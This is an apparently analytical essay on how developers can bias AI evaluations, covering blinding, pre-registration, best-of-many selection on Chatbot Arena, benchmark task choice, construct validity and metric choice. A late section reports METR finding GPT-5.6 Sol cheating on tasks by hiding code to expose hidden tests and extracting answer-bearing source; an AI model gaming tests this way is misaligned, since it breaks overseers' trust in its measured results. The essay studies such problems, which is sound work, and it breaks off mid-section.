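The simplest way to blind a comparison of two AI models is to call them A and B. According to Romano and colleagues, researchers used the same labels when comparing programmers who wrote tests before the code with programmers who wrote them afterwards. The analysts saw only "group A", "group B" and an outcome called "DV1", and learned what these meant after finishing the analysis.

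Fixed labels may not be enough for the company with the 500 programming tasks. If its staff are confident that their model is better, they will assume the label with the higher score is theirs. A coordinator can prevent this by tossing a coin for each task to decide which model is A and which is B. Each label then covers about half of each model's runs, so A and B will have similar scores even if one model is much better. BABAR's reversed curve concealed its effect in much the same way.

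The analyst can still see each verdict, error message and running time. She finds 30 timeouts, divided roughly at random between the labels, and must decide how to treat them without knowing which model had more. She also decides how to handle faulty tasks and unreadable answers, and how to calculate the margin of error. After she has committed to these decisions, the coordinator reveals which model was which, and the company reports the result, whatever it is.

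### When analysts can guess what is hidden

The company's engineers may already know that their model is slow. If so, they can predict that dropping timeouts will help it, and they can argue for that rule even if the labels are scrambled.

Fisher (2021), in *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping*, develops this objection mathematically for medical and social research. Statisticians commonly advise analysts to choose their method of adjustment without seeing the outcomes. Suppose that in a drug study the treated group is, by chance, younger than the untreated group but contains more smokers. Adjusting for smoking will make the drug look better, because smokers tend to do badly. Adjusting for age will make it look worse. An analyst who hasn't seen any outcomes can work this out from general medical knowledge and then adjust for smoking alone.

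How much bias this allows depends on how well the analyst can predict the outcomes. Fisher proves that, under certain assumptions, an analyst who always picks the most favourable adjustment will satisfy

bias when blinded ÷ bias when unblinded ≥ ρ

where ρ² is the share of the variation in untreated outcomes that the background variables explain. If smoking, age and the rest explain 25% of the variation, ρ is 0.5, so blinding removes at most half of the bias. In simulations where the analyst first had to learn the relationship from a separate sample of at least 100 people, the ratio was closer to ρ² or higher, which would be about a quarter in this example. The results also hold for analysts who only sometimes make the self-serving choice.

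The proof concerns the ratio of two biases, and both can be small. If the number of variables to choose from is fixed, both biases shrink towards zero as the sample grows. Fisher also assumes that adjustment is unnecessary, so any selective adjustment can only do harm.

The argument is weaker against blind analysis in physics. When a change in KTeV's data selection shifts the result because of random variation, nobody can predict the direction of the shift, and the secret sign keeps the analysts from seeing it. Blinding therefore works well against choices that exploit random variation, but it helps little when people can foresee the effects of their choices, as a developer that has tested its model for months often can.

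Fisher also argues that hiding outcomes is unnecessary, because analysts can explore one part of the data freely and apply the chosen method to the rest. The company could choose its rules using 100 of the tasks, with names and scores visible, and report results only for the other 400. This fails if the analysts are still allowed to make choices about the 400 after seeing those tasks, since they will have learned from the first 100 which choices help.

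Romano and colleagues asked nine researchers who run software engineering experiments what they thought of blinding the people who extract and analyse the data. The researchers considered it useful and were willing to consider it for their own work. Their main worry was that blinding requires an analyst who didn't run the experiment. One said that within a small group the hidden information becomes an "open secret", and several preferred to involve another group. Asked whether blinding both extraction and analysis would be enough, another replied "Most likely not", because setting up and running the experiment also introduces bias. Nine interviews can't establish how well blinding works, and one researcher wanted trials of the method before conferences required it.

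### What pre-registration changed

Pre-registration moves the commitment to before the data exist, so the analyst can't exploit a chance imbalance she has noticed in the sample. The best-known evidence for its effect comes from large heart-disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) compared trials published before and after 2000, around when researchers began to register their main outcome publicly in advance. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 later ones (8%).

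This is some of the better evidence against complete displacement. If researchers had moved all their bias into the design, for instance by testing drugs against weaker alternatives, the success rate should not have fallen. Kaplan and Irvin found no change in the proportion of trials that compared treatments with a placebo rather than an active treatment. But they compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Ordinary heart treatment improved, for example, which left new treatments less room to show a benefit. The trials were also publicly funded, and a company with a product to launch may try harder to get a favorable result some other way.

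A plan for an AI evaluation could fix in advance the six choices that *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* identifies, from the prompt to the metric, along with a rule for timeouts. Such a plan would be harder to enforce than one for a medical trial. A doctor can't learn a trial's result before treating the patients, but an engineer can run a public benchmark, register the most successful setup and then carry out the official run. The date on the plan is therefore weak evidence that the choices were made before the results were known, unless someone outside the company controls the test items or keeps a record of every run.

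Plans also contain mistakes, and a rule against any change would preserve them. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, publishes dated changes to its methods in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. According to the log, Arena revised its "steerability" score in September 2026. The old score counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned nothing. The new score counts every turn that Arena can judge. The change seems sensible, but Arena made it after the old scores were public, and explained that the old rule had failed to capture an advantage of the newest frontier models. Readers can see from the log that the rule changed and why, but not whether Arena would have chosen the same replacement without knowing which models would rise. An evaluator could address that doubt by choosing among possible replacements with the models' names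 scrambled.

### The best of many attempts

Developers can also bias a result without touching the analysis, by making several attempts and publishing the best. Suppose a company tests N versions of a model that are all equally good. Each score is the model's true strength μ plus random error with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors are independent and follow the normal curve, the highest score will on average be

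expected best score = μ + c·σ

where c depends only on N.

| Versions tested | c | Points the best one gains by luck, if σ is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 |

With ten versions, the best one looks about 15 points better than it is, even though each score was measured fairly. Most of this inflation comes from the first few extra versions, and each further version adds less.

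Real versions differ in quality, and choosing the best of them is also a normal part of developing a product. If their true strengths vary with a standard deviation of τ, the part of the winner's lead that comes from luck is

luck = c·σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With ten versions and both σ and τ equal to 10, the winner will score about 22 points above the average version. Half of that lead will persist when people use the model, and the other half will disappear in a fresh test. Nobody can separate the two halves from the winning score alone, and readers can't even estimate them without knowing how many versions competed.

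### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

This calculation became the subject of a public dispute about Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between answers from unnamed models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased models there under false names. The site published scores only for models that became publicly available. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted ten private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta's total was 43 with the site's separate leaderboard for images included.

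Private testing was common. *Celebrating Community Impact*, a post the site's operators published under its later name, LMArena, reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models. But Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they couldn't show that Meta or anyone else had published the highest-scoring variant.

They therefore tried it themselves, submitting two identical copies of a small model without telling the operators that the copies were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

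LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is true but doesn't answer the complaint, because choosing the higher score exploits that noise. The margins were roughly 20 points on either side, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, so a developer that may keep the higher of two scores for identical models gains about six points on average.

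The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent gains from their simulation, about 50 points from 20 variants in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants' scores differed. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points.

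A rough calculation supports the operators on this point. For evenly matched models, the standard error of an Arena score is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes, or 6 points after 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equally good variants would then gain about 14 points, close to the operators' figure. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Variation that large would have to include real differences in quality, which aren't a distortion. After only 1,000 votes, though, the standard error is 11 points and the best of 50 would gain about 25. Even an 11-point gain can move a model past several close competitors.

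LMArena added that the bias disappears as visitors cast new votes on the released model. If the operators pool the private votes with the new ones, an 11-point advantage from 3,000 private votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to about one point after 30,000. If they discard the private votes, the advantage disappears immediately.

Fresh votes can't remove the advantage a developer gains by learning what visitors like. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they trained a model on a mixture that was 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by a model, so the same gain might not appear among human voters.

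Both parties had a stake in the argument. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than its commercial competitors. Singh and colleagues thought only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could do the same, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025 alone.

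The entry on the leaderboard could also differ from the model people could download. In April 2025, the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw it, and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena's operators adopted neither proposal. They defend private testing as a way to help developers find their best models, and they argue for publishing only the scores of available models because other people can check those scores.

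Arena says that since September 2025 its leaderboard has marked a score as "preliminary" if visitors cast the votes before the model's release, and that the label stays until enough new votes arrive. Arena's policy in force in April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. It doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a developer tried, and it doesn't require Arena to discard the private votes.

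The same policy is much stricter about models that are already public. Once a test of such a model begins, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score whatever it is, so the commitment comes before the result is known. A developer can avoid the risk by testing privately first, so the commitment mainly binds developers who don't. For models that Arena offers to visitors just before their official release, the developer must also confirm in writing that the version offered is identical to the one released.

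Publishing the number of private variants beside each score would take little effort and reveal no secrets about an unreleased product. A reader who knew that a model was the best of 27 variants, and that σ was about 10, could work out that luck had probably added no more than 20 points. The same disclosure would help with scores that developers produce on their own machines, where no outside host can count the attempts.

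### A plan that favours its author

A developer can follow its plan exactly and still produce a biased result if it wrote the plan to suit its model. Suppose the developer knows that its model usually finishes a programming task within 40 minutes, while a rival's model often needs 90. It registers a limit of one hour per task, hands the test to an outside laboratory and promises to publish whatever the result is. The analysts work blind, the laboratory makes one run, and the rival's model loses points on every task it would have finished in the second hour. None of these precautions changes the developer's expected advantage. Sponsors of drug trials can likewise register an unsuitable dose of a competitor's drug years in advance.

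Publishing the plan at least lets other people object while the result is still unknown, as BABAR's reviewers do. When a company compares its model with a competitor's, the best reviewer may be the competitor, which knows what its own model needs and has the opposite interest. If the competitor asked for a two-hour limit after the run, the request would look like an excuse, but before the run neither side can be sure how much the change will matter.

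## Choosing the tasks and the data

A developer that writes the plan for an evaluation usually chooses the tasks too, and that choice can decide the winner before either model has answered a question. Suppose two models would get these scores on six kinds of office work, where tasks 1 to 3 involve drafting letters and tasks 4 to 6 involve checking accounts:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average, all six | Average, tasks 1–4 |
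|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 65 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 62 | 52 | 42 | 56 | 60.5 |

B leads by one point over all six tasks, but A leads by 4.5 points over the first four. Blinded graders, a perfect scoring program or a sealed run would not change either result, because every score in the table is correct.

A's developer has to choose tasks carefully to win. Of the 15 ways to pick four of the six tasks, A leads in only the three that include all the letter-writing tasks. The average over all six isn't neutral either, since somebody decided to stop at six. If somebody added a fourth letter-writing task on which A was ten points better, A would lead over all seven. We can't say which average is right until we specify what work the tasks are supposed to represent.

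### From the label to the announcement

The name a developer gives a test can affect which omissions people notice. If the test is called "business writing", the developer can leave out accounting tasks without anyone noticing. Even if it chooses the broader name "office work", it still has to decide how many tasks of each kind to write. An engineer who has watched the model draft good letters for months will probably find it easier to think of more letter-writing tasks.

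Benchmark builders discard some of their items, often because they are too easy. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) passes on advice from Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, that the best models should score only 0.1% to 10% on a new benchmark. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer. But the easiest way to get scores that low is to keep the questions that current models fail, so the choice of questions depends on which models the builders try.

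Suppose two equally good models each solve 500 of 1,000 candidate questions, 350 of which both solve. The builders test only model A and keep the 500 questions it failed. Model B solves 150 of these, so it scores 30% while A scores zero. A might solve a few by luck in a fresh run, but it would still be far behind. This gap could appear even if every remaining question were sound and the scoring were perfect. Filtering against both models would treat A and B alike, but it would favour any third model the builders hadn't tested.

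Finally, the developer chooses which benchmarks to put in its announcement, and sometimes which version of the model to run on each. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If A and B were two versions of one company's model, reporting the better version on each task would give an average of 61, which no customer could get from either version.

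### How often the choice of tasks changes the winner

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the ranking of older models depended on the choice of tasks. It took the scores of about 55 models on the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, and ranked the models on each of the 70 possible sets of four tasks. These rankings had six different winners and almost 60 different versions of the top three.

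About 50 of the models, however, could not have won on any set of four tasks. Choosing the tasks selectively mainly helped models already near the top, where developers compete most closely.

A model can also have the highest average score without being the best at any single task. On Long Range Arena, which tests how models handle long inputs, the model with the best overall score didn't come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues ranked separately. Someone who needed a model for only one of those tasks would have done better with a different one.

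Dehghani and colleagues call the choice of tasks a lottery, since a method can lose simply because researchers have settled on tasks that don't suit it. They also describe researchers in fields with no standard tests fitting the tests to the method, perhaps without realising it, and call this "rigging the lottery". For example, some papers on game-playing programs used 49 Atari games and others used 57.

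Forecasting researchers often have that freedom. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 methods on widely used datasets, such as tourism and traffic figures, and looked for the selection of datasets that made each method look best. With four datasets, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could finish in the top three. With three datasets, which is also common in published papers, the shares were 54% and 92%. One method, TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, but could still come first overall when six datasets were chosen to favor it.

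These figures show what a determined researcher could achieve rather than what researchers usually do. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a public collection of datasets for classification, demonstrates this with a deliberately silly method that throws away the first quarter of every series. The paper reports the method's results on 20 datasets that were picked after the results were known. The method beat the standard one on all 20, although it was clearly a bad idea on the archive as a whole. The paper points out that an outsider can't tell whether researchers chose a subset before or after they saw the scores.

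### Which benchmarks companies report

It is common to say, as *GardenBench* (2026) does, that AI companies report their results selectively. But a missing score is hard to interpret.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for example, came out without scores for MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that Indian models do best on these benchmarks. Several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, so it no longer separates them well, and the companies may have left it out for that reason rather than to avoid a comparison. The paper adds that companies may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or for strategic reasons, and a missing score doesn't show which reason applied.

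A company can also publish its own new benchmark along with a new model. According to *VERA-MH* (2026), which presents a safety test for mental health chatbots, this can make the model look better than its competitors, probably because the developer could use the benchmark during training. Companies also have innocent reasons for publishing one, since a new model may do things that no existing benchmark tests.

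The best statistical test of selective reporting, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), found little sign of it. The paper combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score for each model. It divides recent benchmarks into nine that at least one of eight large AI developers had reported and ten that none had. If developers train for the benchmarks they report, or report the ones on which their models do well, models should look more capable on the nine reported benchmarks.

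They did, but only by 0.12 units, compared with the roughly 0.55 units by which the best models improve each year. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced a gap of that size (the average p-value was 0.22). With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

The test also can't detect the kind of selection that would most affect a ranking, which is each company favouring benchmarks that flatter its own model. It only measures whether developers as a group favour flattering benchmarks. A benchmark counts as reported if any of the eight developers published a score on it even once, so a popular benchmark would stay in the reported group even if one company dropped it whenever its own model did badly.

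*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* repeated its analysis on 100 random subsets of the benchmarks, and the estimated rate of progress mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This suggests that the choice of benchmarks makes little difference to the broad trend, though it matters more when comparing models of similar strength with different specialities. The paper cites an analysis by Burnham, which found that, apart from general capability, models differ mainly in how far they show a pattern of strong programming but weaker vision and mathematics, which is typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic would therefore gain from a table full of programming tests, and a competitor from adding vision tests.

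### What a benchmark's name promises

Even a table that includes every benchmark can mislead if the benchmarks' names don't match what they measure. A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures what it is named for, and many benchmarks come with little evidence that they do.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences up to 2024. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

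Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined set of possible tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 after correction for chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which may be better or worse. It doesn't show that the weaknesses favour anyone, but they do let a company choose among several tests called "reasoning" that may measure different things.

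Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks measure the capabilities they are named after. If they do, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models in a similar order, and should agree with each other more than with a knowledge benchmark. But benchmarks of different capabilities often agreed about as well as benchmarks of the same one. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore evidence that a model is strong, but not much evidence about its reasoning in particular.

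### Can any benchmark measure general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) makes the more radical objection that no dataset can measure general ability, because every dataset is finite and somebody chose its contents for a particular purpose. The paper compares benchmarks presented as general to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

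Their two main examples are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30, and narrowed them down partly by licensing and file format. They did not base the list on a theory of language understanding. Yet when a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE in 2021, the company called it a milestone towards general AI. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of the photographs whose origin was known came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

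Raji and colleagues also think this misuses the common task method that revived speech recognition. That method worked for narrow, practical problems, where anyone could see whether the test resembled the job. They argue that the same method can produce the kind of hype it was meant to prevent when the goal is as vague as "language understanding".

Benchmark scores do seem to reflect a general ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a single number per model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, and Desai and colleagues' results on capability benchmarks support the same conclusion. These results justify saying that one model is much stronger overall than another. They give less support to a claim based on a lead of one or two points, and they don't show that the ability extends to work unlike any of the benchmarks.

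Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks remain useful for specific tasks that their creators describe clearly. In the office example, A averages 70 on letters and B averages 60, while on accounts A averages 40 and B averages 52. A buyer learns more from those two results than from either overall average. But the buyer needs to see both, and A's developer may publish only the results for letters.

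### Tasks that make a risk look small

A company that wants a low score on a safety test can choose tasks that rarely reveal the problem. Suppose a model gives harmful help for 1% of blunt requests and 20% of requests disguised as fiction. If 95% of the test requests are blunt and the rest are disguised, the model fails about 2% of the time. If half are disguised, it fails 10.5% of the time. Even a test that matched ordinary traffic could understate the danger, because people who want harmful help will try different approaches until they find one that works.

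On tests of dangerous abilities, a company can get a low score by making the tasks too hard. If a hacking test included only attacks on well-defended networks, a model that can break into a small business's network would score zero, the same as a model that can't hack at all. So Press's advice to write tasks that current models fail is risky for a test meant to give early warning, though it is sensible for tracking progress.

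A company could also choose the safety benchmark on which its model does best. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly about which models were better. All the benchmarks could still be valid, because "safety" and "bias" may each cover several different things.

A common test of social bias, BBQ, gives the model a short scene and a question about it. In one scene, a young man is talking to an elderly man, and the question is which of them has trouble remembering things. The scene doesn't say, so a model that names the elderly man is relying on a stereotype. In other questions the scene does give the answer, so the score also depends on careful reading. Desai and colleagues found that ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave results closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ is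 often the only bias benchmark in recent commercial releases. A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model has mostly become better at reading.

In *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) tested five models for nationality bias in three ways. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second when a model judge rated its answers to prejudiced questions, and third when they measured whether its tone changed with the nationality in the prompt. The judge was a larger Llama model, so a preference for its own model family may have raised Llama 3.1 8B's rank. Five models are also too few to show how often rankings change with the method. Still, a company that tried all three methods could have reported only the result it liked best and described that result accurately.

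The law mostly lets companies choose the tasks and data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, to use standardised, up-to-date evaluation methods. But El Filali and Bedar note that it gives little guidance on what these methods are. NIST's voluntary framework calls for documented tests but doesn't specify which would be enough.

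### Remedies and the evidence for them

Drawing the tasks at random from an agreed list would stop a developer from favouring its own model in the selection. If the two companies in the office example drew four of the six tasks at random, A would lead in three of the 15 possible draws. Averaged over all the draws, B would lead by one point, as it does on the full list. A single draw can still mislead, so the companies should draw as many tasks as they can run. An outsider should make the draw so that neither company can redraw until it likes the result. The companies must also agree on the list first, which may be the hardest part. For safety tests, evaluators would need to sample deliberately from rare but dangerous requests.

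Another remedy is to let outsiders or competitors write the tasks. Suppose A's developer had written the three letter tasks and B's developer the three accounts tasks. If they published the results for each set separately, readers would see that each model wins on its own developer's tasks, which is hidden when the overall averages differ by only one point. A company might write contrived tasks that only its own model can solve, so each should be able to challenge the other's tasks before the run. In the bioinformatics experiment that swapped two teams' study designs, three of the four methods did worse on the other team's design. This shows that the choice of designer affects the results, but not that mixing designers makes them correct.

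A fixed list of benchmarks would make omissions easier to see. Wang and colleagues chose which benchmarks to audit by collecting the results tables from five developers' recent release reports and keeping the benchmarks that at least two of the developers cited. A similar list could serve as the minimum set of benchmarks to report at every launch. No developer could add a benchmark on its own, but the list would still leave out any that all the developers preferred to avoid. Developers would also train for the listed benchmarks, and somebody would have to replace the ones that had become too easy.

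*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, and lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with current reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with this standard and found that they varied considerably. It suggests that developers publish in advance which results would indicate a substantial increase in risk, though they could revise this later. This would make it harder for a company to dismiss a worrying result, but the company would still choose the tests.

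There is no good evidence yet that any of these remedies reduces developer bias in AI evaluations. Roque and colleagues found that using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%. That calculation used a fixed set of scores. It shows that longer lists of datasets leave less room for selection, but not how a company would respond if it had to use a longer list. The drop in successful heart-disease trials after pre-registration is closer to a real test, but it comes from another field.

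Outsiders could measure the effect fairly directly by running several companies' models, under the same conditions, on every benchmark that appears in any of the companies' launch tables. They could then compare each model's lead on the benchmarks its own company chose with its lead on those its competitors chose. If the companies later adopted a common list and published extra benchmarks of their own, repeating the comparison would show whether selection had decreased or had moved to the extras.

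## Choosing the metric, the success rule and the harness

Two companies can use the same tasks and still name different winners if they combine the scores differently, define success differently, or run the models with different software. A computer can apply these choices to every answer without further human judgement, but the choices can change the reported result by more than the usual gap between competing models.

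### Ten steps and one score

Suppose an office task has ten steps, and a model gets each step right with probability 0.90, independently of the others. It will complete the whole task 35% of the time (0.90¹⁰). A newer model that gets each step right with probability 0.95 will complete it 60% of the time. Its developer can truthfully announce either a rise from 90% to 95% of steps or a rise from 35% to 60% of tasks.

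| Chance of getting each step right | Steps completed | Tasks with all ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 59.9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90.4% |

In a break-in test, an all-or-nothing score suits a developer that wants a low number, and it gives a later warning than the share of steps the model gets right. A model that gets 70% of the steps right completes fewer than 3% of the break-ins and looks harmless, but a successor that gets 90% right will complete more than a third.

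The choice of cut-off can also reverse a ranking. Berrayana and colleagues imagine a model whose answers a judge rates 0 out of 10 for social bias half the time and 10 the other half, and a second model whose answers all get a 5. Both average 5. If the evaluator counts answers rated above 6 as biased, half of the first model's answers are biased and none of the second's are. With a cut-off of 4, all of the second model's answers count as biased, but still only half of the first's.

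### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The ten-step arithmetic underlies a dispute about how AI models improve. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed the jumps to "the researcher's choice of metric".

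If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, it gets all *L* tokens right with probability *p*ᴸ, which rises steeply once *p* is high. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls linearly as *p* rises. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, the sudden jumps in its scores became smooth curves.

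One reply is that the smooth metric measures the wrong thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but its answer differs from the correct one by only one token. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance improved steadily with model size and then levelled off. But it correlated only weakly with the share of words the models unscrambled correctly, so it poorly predicted when they would succeed.

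Other researchers found jumps that remain when the metric changes. The 2022 paper had already rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability that a model assigned to the correct option in multiple-choice exams. Although this measure is continuous, it began to rise only once the model's training error fell below a certain level.

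Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small language models of five sizes through training, with ten random starting points for each size. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply. The timing of this jump varied between starting points, and it usually came sooner in larger models. Copying certain internal patterns from just after the jump into the model from just before it recovered most of the improvement, so something inside these models had changed abruptly. However, the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and the tasks were very simple.

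The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps. A developer's chart of a sudden jump is therefore hard to interpret unless it also shows a continuous measure, such as the probability of the right answer.

### Full and partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts and emails. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The scoring software checks an average of 27 points per task and gives each task a score *s* between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes out the two metrics for *N* tasks:

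partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

| Model | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |

Opus 4.7 beats GPT-5.5 on full completion but trails it slightly on the partial score, so Anthropic and OpenAI could each have published a table with its own model ahead. This kind of split can happen when one model's errors are concentrated in fewer tasks. For example, a model that completes four tasks out of ten and gets a fifth of the way through the others has a partial score of 52%, while one that gets nine-tenths of the way through all ten scores 90% without completing any. The differences between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are small, about six tasks on full completion and less than a point on the partial score, so chance could account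 for either.

OSWorld 2.0's primary metric is full completion. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, reports a score of 72.6% for Astra, but this is a partial score on a later version of the benchmark, restricted to the tasks that work without the internet. Comparing it with June's best result of 20.6%, which came from a different model, could mislead a reader into thinking that performance had more than tripled. Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8% is a better comparison, though it still covers a different set of tasks. OpenAI labelled the metric and the subset in its results table but not in the paragraph that presents the score.

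### When a run breaks the rules

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. A program can check whether an agent's code passes the tests, but somebody has to decide what to do when the agent passes by cheating.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

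| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 20 fail and 30 involve cheating. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon magnifies such differences because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and estimates of 71 or 270 hours depend on extending a curve far beyond the data.

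Each rule can be defended for a different purpose. Counting cheating as failure shows what the model achieved within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success might suit someone who wants to know what the model can accomplish by any means, but reading out an answer key isn't the skill the task was meant to test. Discarding the runs means assuming that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on hard tasks. In this case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

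People therefore still have to decide which runs were cheating and how to count them. Cheating may also depend on the wording of the instructions, as METR points out, so whoever writes the prompt can affect how many of these decisions there are to make. Unearned passes in programming tests raise the same problem.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, it would be far ahead of both. METR had its usual rule in place before it saw the result, which protects against choosing a rule to suit the model. But it considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement, and relied on other evidence to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors. That evidence included benchmark scores from OpenAI, which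 also had the right to approve METR's post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

### The curve behind a time horizon

METR doesn't have a task for every possible length, so it fits a curve to each model's results on about 230 tasks. METR (2026) gives the formula in a post about its modelling assumptions:

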